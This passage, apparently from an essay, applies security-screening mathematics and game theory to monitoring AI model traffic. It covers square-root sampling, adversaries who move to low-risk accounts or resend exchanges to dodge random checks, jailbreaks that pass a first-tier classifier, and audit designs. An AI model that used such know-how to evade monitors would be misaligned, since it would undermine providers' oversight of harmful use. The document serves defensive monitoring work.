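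If the criminal is person i, the search takes an average of 1/qᵢ draws, just as rolling a six takes an average of six rolls. Averaging over everyone who might be the criminal gives

mean number of inspections = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

If the inspector picks people uniformly at random, every qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If the inspector picks them in proportion to their risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Picking in proportion to risk is therefore no better than picking uniformly, even if the risk scores are perfectly accurate.

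The best draws lie in between. As qᵢ rises, the term pᵢ/qᵢ falls at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². If this rate is higher for one person than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first shortens the search. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for everybody, which makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Someone nine times as likely to be the criminal should be inspected three times as often.

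Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, one of which is malicious. As in the earlier three-class example, 1% of accounts hold 60% of the risk, 9% hold 30%, and 90% hold 10%.

| How the provider picks accounts to review | Mean number of reviews until it finds the malicious one |
|---|---|
| Repeated draws, uniform | 100,000 |
| Repeated draws, in proportion to risk | 100,000 |
| Repeated draws, in proportion to the square root of risk | 29,400 |
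| Each account once, in random order | 50,000 |
| Each account once, riskiest first | 7,450 |

Drawing accounts in proportion to risk fails because it repeatedly selects the same innocent high-risk accounts. The malicious account has only a 10% chance of being in the low-risk class, but if it is there, it comes up on average once in 900,000 draws. That case contributes 90,000 of the 100,000 reviews expected before the account is found. The square-root rule reviews a high-risk account 23 times as often as a low-risk one, instead of 540 times.

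### Objections to the rule

The title of Schneier's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (2009) overstates the result, as some of his readers pointed out. The square-root rule is itself a form of profiling, and in the example it needs fewer than a third as many reviews as uniform draws.

A more serious objection is that Press minimised the wrong quantity. An airport has a limited number of inspections, so it can't keep inspecting until it finds an attacker. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, therefore proposed minimising the probability that an attacker gets through. According to Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, Meng also corrected formulas in a follow-up by Press that had allowed probabilities above 1.

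In the example, a limit on reviews reverses the ranking. With 5,000 reviews, drawing accounts in proportion to risk finds the malicious account 62% of the time, compared with 36% for the square-root rule and 5% for uniform draws. Reviewing the 5,000 riskiest accounts once each finds it 73% of the time.

The rule also depends on inspecting the same people repeatedly. *The mathematics of profiling* (2012), a blog post, points out that a hijacker needs to get weapons past security only once, so the unit to inspect is the ticket rather than the person, and there is no danger of searching the same ticket repeatedly. An exchange is like a ticket in this respect. An account is more like a person, but a provider can sort its accounts by risk and record its reviews, which Press's inspector can't do.

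Hoogstrate and Klaassen give the best order for an inspector who can choose whom to inspect next but may fail to recognise the criminal. If each review recognises a malicious account with probability s, the inspector should next take the account with the highest value of

p × (1 − s)ᵐ × s

where m is the number of reviews it has already passed. With s at 90% in the example, the provider would review the high-risk class twice, the medium class once, the high-risk class a third time and the medium class a second time before it looked at any low-risk account. This assumes that successive reviews of an account make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if the same classifier does them all.

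Press also assumes that the criminal doesn't react to the policy. A provider that always reviews the riskiest accounts first may never reach the low-risk ones, and an adversary who knows this will try to get a low-risk account.

### Screening as a game

Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) allow for such an adversary in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, using what they call a threat screening game. The screener first commits to a random policy. The adversary knows the policy but not the outcome of the random draws, and chooses the attack that does the most damage on average. Games in which one side commits first are called Stackelberg games.

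At an airport, the adversary chooses a time window, a flight and a method of attack, but can't choose the risk level that the airport has assigned. The screener chooses how many travellers in each category, meaning a combination of risk level and flight, go through each team. A team is a set of devices, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector. For a given window, category and method,

detection = Σ Eₜ × nₜ/N

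where N is the number of travellers in the category, nₜ is the number that team t screens, and Eₜ is the team's chance of detecting that method. The screener then solves

maximise Σ zₖ × sₖ, with sₖ ≤ detection × (outcome if caught) + (1 − detection) × (outcome if missed)

Here zₖ is the probability that the adversary is of type k, for example one with a low risk level. The inequality must hold for every window, flight and method open to that type, so sₖ is the screener's outcome against the type's best attack. In each window, every traveller must also go to exactly one team, and no type of device can handle more travellers than its capacity.

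This is almost an ordinary linear programme, but its solution may send an average of 2.8 travellers to a team, and the airport can only send a whole number. It has to pick at random among whole-number plans that average 2.8, and sometimes no such set of plans stays within every device's capacity. Brown and colleagues prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. Their approximate method adjusts the capacity limits until a workable set of plans exists, and in their tests it matched the theoretical upper bound.

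In the three-class example, the solution to the game combines scoring with random selection. The second tier can again check 5% of traffic and catches 90% of harm, while the first tier alone catches 50%. If between about 74% and 98% of adversaries (weighted by damage) can move to whichever class gets the fewest checks, the best policy is to check the whole high-risk class and a random 4% of everything else.

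| Policy | Harm caught if nobody can move | Half can move | 90% can move | Everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest first | 79.3% | 64.7% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| All of the high class, random 4% of the rest | 74.6% | 63.1% | 53.9% | 51.6% |
| Random selection | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The mixed policy always performs close to the best of the three, but its random part adds only 1.6 percentage points when all adversaries can move. A 4% chance of a second check gives little protection against a single harmful exchange.

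Random checks work much better against an adversary who needs many answers. Suppose someone has a jailbreak that always gets past the first tier, and the provider sends a random 1% of cleared exchanges to a second tier that catches 90% of harmful ones. The chance of at least one flag is 36% after 50 exchanges and 99% after 500. But the flags would be very unreliable by themselves. In the running example, this policy would produce up to 950 false flags a day and about one correct flag every 22 days. A flag from a random check is therefore a good reason to examine the rest of the account, but not enough to justify a ban.

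Random checks also require that the adversary can't react to being selected. A reader of Schneier's *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007) described how his family got kosher meat through Mexican customs, where a random light picked people for inspection. When one of them got a red light, another who got a green light carried the bag. A user whose exchange fails a random check could resend it, with a 99% chance of avoiding the check. A provider can avoid this problem by running its random checks after it sends the answer, without any visible sign, and using the results to decide which accounts to investigate.

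### What researchers have simulated and deployed

Brown and colleagues worked with TSA on a planned system called DARMS, which would set each passenger's screening by both risk level and flight. They tested the model on randomly generated games and averaged the results of 30 games for each reported figure. Policies that used both factors did better than policies that used risk level alone or treated everyone the same. This is unsurprising, because a planner who can distinguish flights can also ignore the difference. The size of the gain depends on invented values for the flights.

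The 2016 model also assumes that the screener knows exactly how many travellers will arrive in each window. *Staying Ahead of the Game* (Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, the airport knows how many people are booked on each flight but not when they will turn up. The share of a category that goes to each team is a linear function of the number who have arrived so far. Travellers can also overflow into the next window, with a fixed penalty for each one delayed. The screener plans for the worst pattern of arrivals.

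In simulations with ten windows, a plan based on average arrivals exceeded its capacity limits about 98% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the robust plan. Even after Mc Carthy and colleagues patched the average-based plan by letting excess passengers wait or sending them to any team with room, the robust plan did more than 50% better on average and more than 100% better in the worst case. These improvements are measured on an arbitrary scale that combines missed attacks and delays, so they don't translate into detection rates. The failure of the average-based plan is the more useful result for an AI provider, whose traffic is at least as hard to predict as passenger arrivals.

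Security agencies have used related games to schedule patrols. ARMOR, a program at Los Angeles airport, randomised the placement of police checkpoints on inbound roads and assigned dog teams to terminals. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) report that police made more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms after ARMOR began. This is weak evidence because arrests can rise for many reasons. Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) list a scheduler for US air marshals, in use since 2009, and one for Coast Guard patrols in Boston, in use since 2011. Patrols are an easier problem than screening because they don't have to process a stream of harmless people.

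Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) conclude in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* that game theory in cybersecurity largely fails to represent the uncertainties that matter most in each application. The same criticism applies to the three-class example, because its best policy depends on the share of adversaries who can move, which no provider knows.

### Why small audits reveal little

In the running example, the first tier clears about 9.5 million exchanges a day, 5 of which are harmful. A provider could try to discover these misses by checking cleared exchanges at random. If it spreads n checks over many days, the chance that they include no harmful exchange is about

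exp(−n × 5 ÷ 9,500,000)

This falls to 5% when n is about 5.7 million. If the check detects only 90% of harmful exchanges, as the second tier does, the provider needs n to be 6.3 million.

The computing may be feasible. With the fifteen servers that the afternoon peak requires, the second tier has enough idle time for about 364,000 extra checks a day, so the audit would take 17 days. Reviewing the flags is a bigger problem. At a 1% false positive rate, the audit would produce 63,000 false flags and about three correct ones, and at five minutes each, reviewers would need 5,250 hours. The real false positive rate should be lower, because cleared exchanges are mostly easy ones, but even a tenth of that work, 525 hours, is a lot for three cases.

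A smaller audit will probably find nothing, which proves little. When n random checks find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% level. Suppose the provider knows that the first tier escalates 95 harmful exchanges a day, and that its auditors never overlook harm:

| Random checks, none of them harmful | Harmful exchanges that the first tier could be clearing each day | Lowest plausible recall |
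|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,850 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 285 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 77% |
| 5,700,000 | 5 | 95% |

An audit of 10,000 exchanges therefore can't distinguish an excellent first tier from a nearly useless one. Finding one or two misses wouldn't be conclusive either. To estimate the number of misses to within half of its true value, the provider would need to find about 16 of them, which would take around 30 million checks even if the auditors made no mistakes.

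A random sample is much better for measuring the false positive rate than the miss rate, because almost everything in it is harmless. With 10,000 exchanges, a provider can measure a false positive rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues used random traffic to measure false positives on long prompts, but their miss rates and OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5 came from test sets. Anthropic couldn't measure how much harm its system missed from its silent run on real traffic.

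### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Exchanges that score just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with very low scores. The provider can check them more often and then correct for doing so. If it checks an exchange with probability π and finds harm, that exchange stands for 1/π harmful ones:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the harmful exchanges found

When harm is rare, the variance of the estimated number of misses is roughly Σ h/π, where h is the probability that an exchange is harmful and π is the probability that it is checked. This has the same form as Press's Σ p/q, so the best π is proportional to the square root of h. The square-root rule is more useful here than for catching criminals, because an auditor does want to minimise this sum. Suppose 4 of the 5 daily misses are among the 500,000 highest-scoring cleared exchanges, and the fifth is somewhere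 in the other 9 million. The rule would then check each exchange in the first group at about 8.5 times the rate of those in the second.

With 100,000 checks a day, the provider would make about 32,000 in the high-scoring group and 68,000 in the rest. It would need only 41% as many checks as a uniform audit of the same accuracy. The reduction is limited because the one low-scoring miss is so hard to find. If 99% of misses were in the high-scoring group, the provider would need only 11% as many checks.

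The provider should also check exchanges that score well below the threshold, because a jailbreak that the probe reliably scores as safe produces misses with very low scores, and those are the most important to find. In this example, each harmful exchange found in the low-scoring group would represent about 132 misses, compared with 16 in the other group. A single find could therefore change the estimate greatly, so the provider should investigate how that exchange got through before relying much on the estimate. The provider can also look for likely misses using signals other than the probe's score, such as earlier flags on the same account.

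### Planting known attacks

A provider can write harmful exchanges itself, send them through the live system from ordinary-looking accounts, and count how many the first tier escalates. If the first tier misses 15 out of 300, its true miss rate for such exchanges is probably between 3% and 8%. This method takes hundreds of checks instead of millions because every planted exchange is harmful, and it also tests the software between the tiers.

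As with covert tests at airports, the measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of attack that the provider plants. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed far more red-team attacks than long ones, so a provider could greatly change its measured miss rate by changing the mix of attacks. Planted tests are more reliable for detecting changes. If the first tier catches 285 of the same 300 exchanges every day and then only 255 after a model update, the update has almost certainly weakened that tier.

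Planted cases can also test human reviewers, but people make more mistakes on things they rarely see. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs for mismatches, found this effect even when the rarer kind of case made up 20% of the total. The paper suggests that errors would be more common in real identity checks, where probably fewer than 1% of IDs are fake. A reviewer who sees many planted attacks may therefore do better than one doing normal work. Classifiers that judge each exchange separately don't have this problem.

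### Rechecking stored traffic

A provider that keeps exchanges for a month can search them again with a better classifier or for a newly discovered jailbreak. In the running example, a month of cleared traffic contains 285 million exchanges, including 150 misses. Running the second tier on all of them would take more than two years of its idle time, so the provider first needs a filter that uses less compute. A new activation probe takes more compute on stored exchanges than on live traffic, because the provider must run the model over the text again unless it has stored the activations.

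Suppose the new filter selects 0.1% of the cleared exchanges, including half of the 150 misses. The second tier could check those 285,000 exchanges in less than a day of idle time, and would find about 67 of the misses. Since the first tier escalated 2,850 harmful exchanges that month, the provider would know that the first tier's recall was at most 98%. This upper limit complements the lower limit that a random audit gives when it finds nothing.

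If the new filter's misses are independent of the first tier's, the provider can estimate the first tier's recall. It runs the filter on the escalated exchanges too, then calculates what share of the harmful exchanges the filter selects were ones the first tier had already escalated. Here that would be 1,425 out of 1,500, or 95%, which matches the first tier's true recall. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and checking what share of a second catch has marks.

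The estimate is too high if the filter and the first tier tend to miss the same things. If the filter selected only 15 of the 150 misses instead of 75, the provider would calculate a recall of 99%. A new version of the same probe, trained on the same attacks, would be particularly likely to miss what the first tier missed. A filter that works differently is a better choice, even if it is somewhat less accurate.
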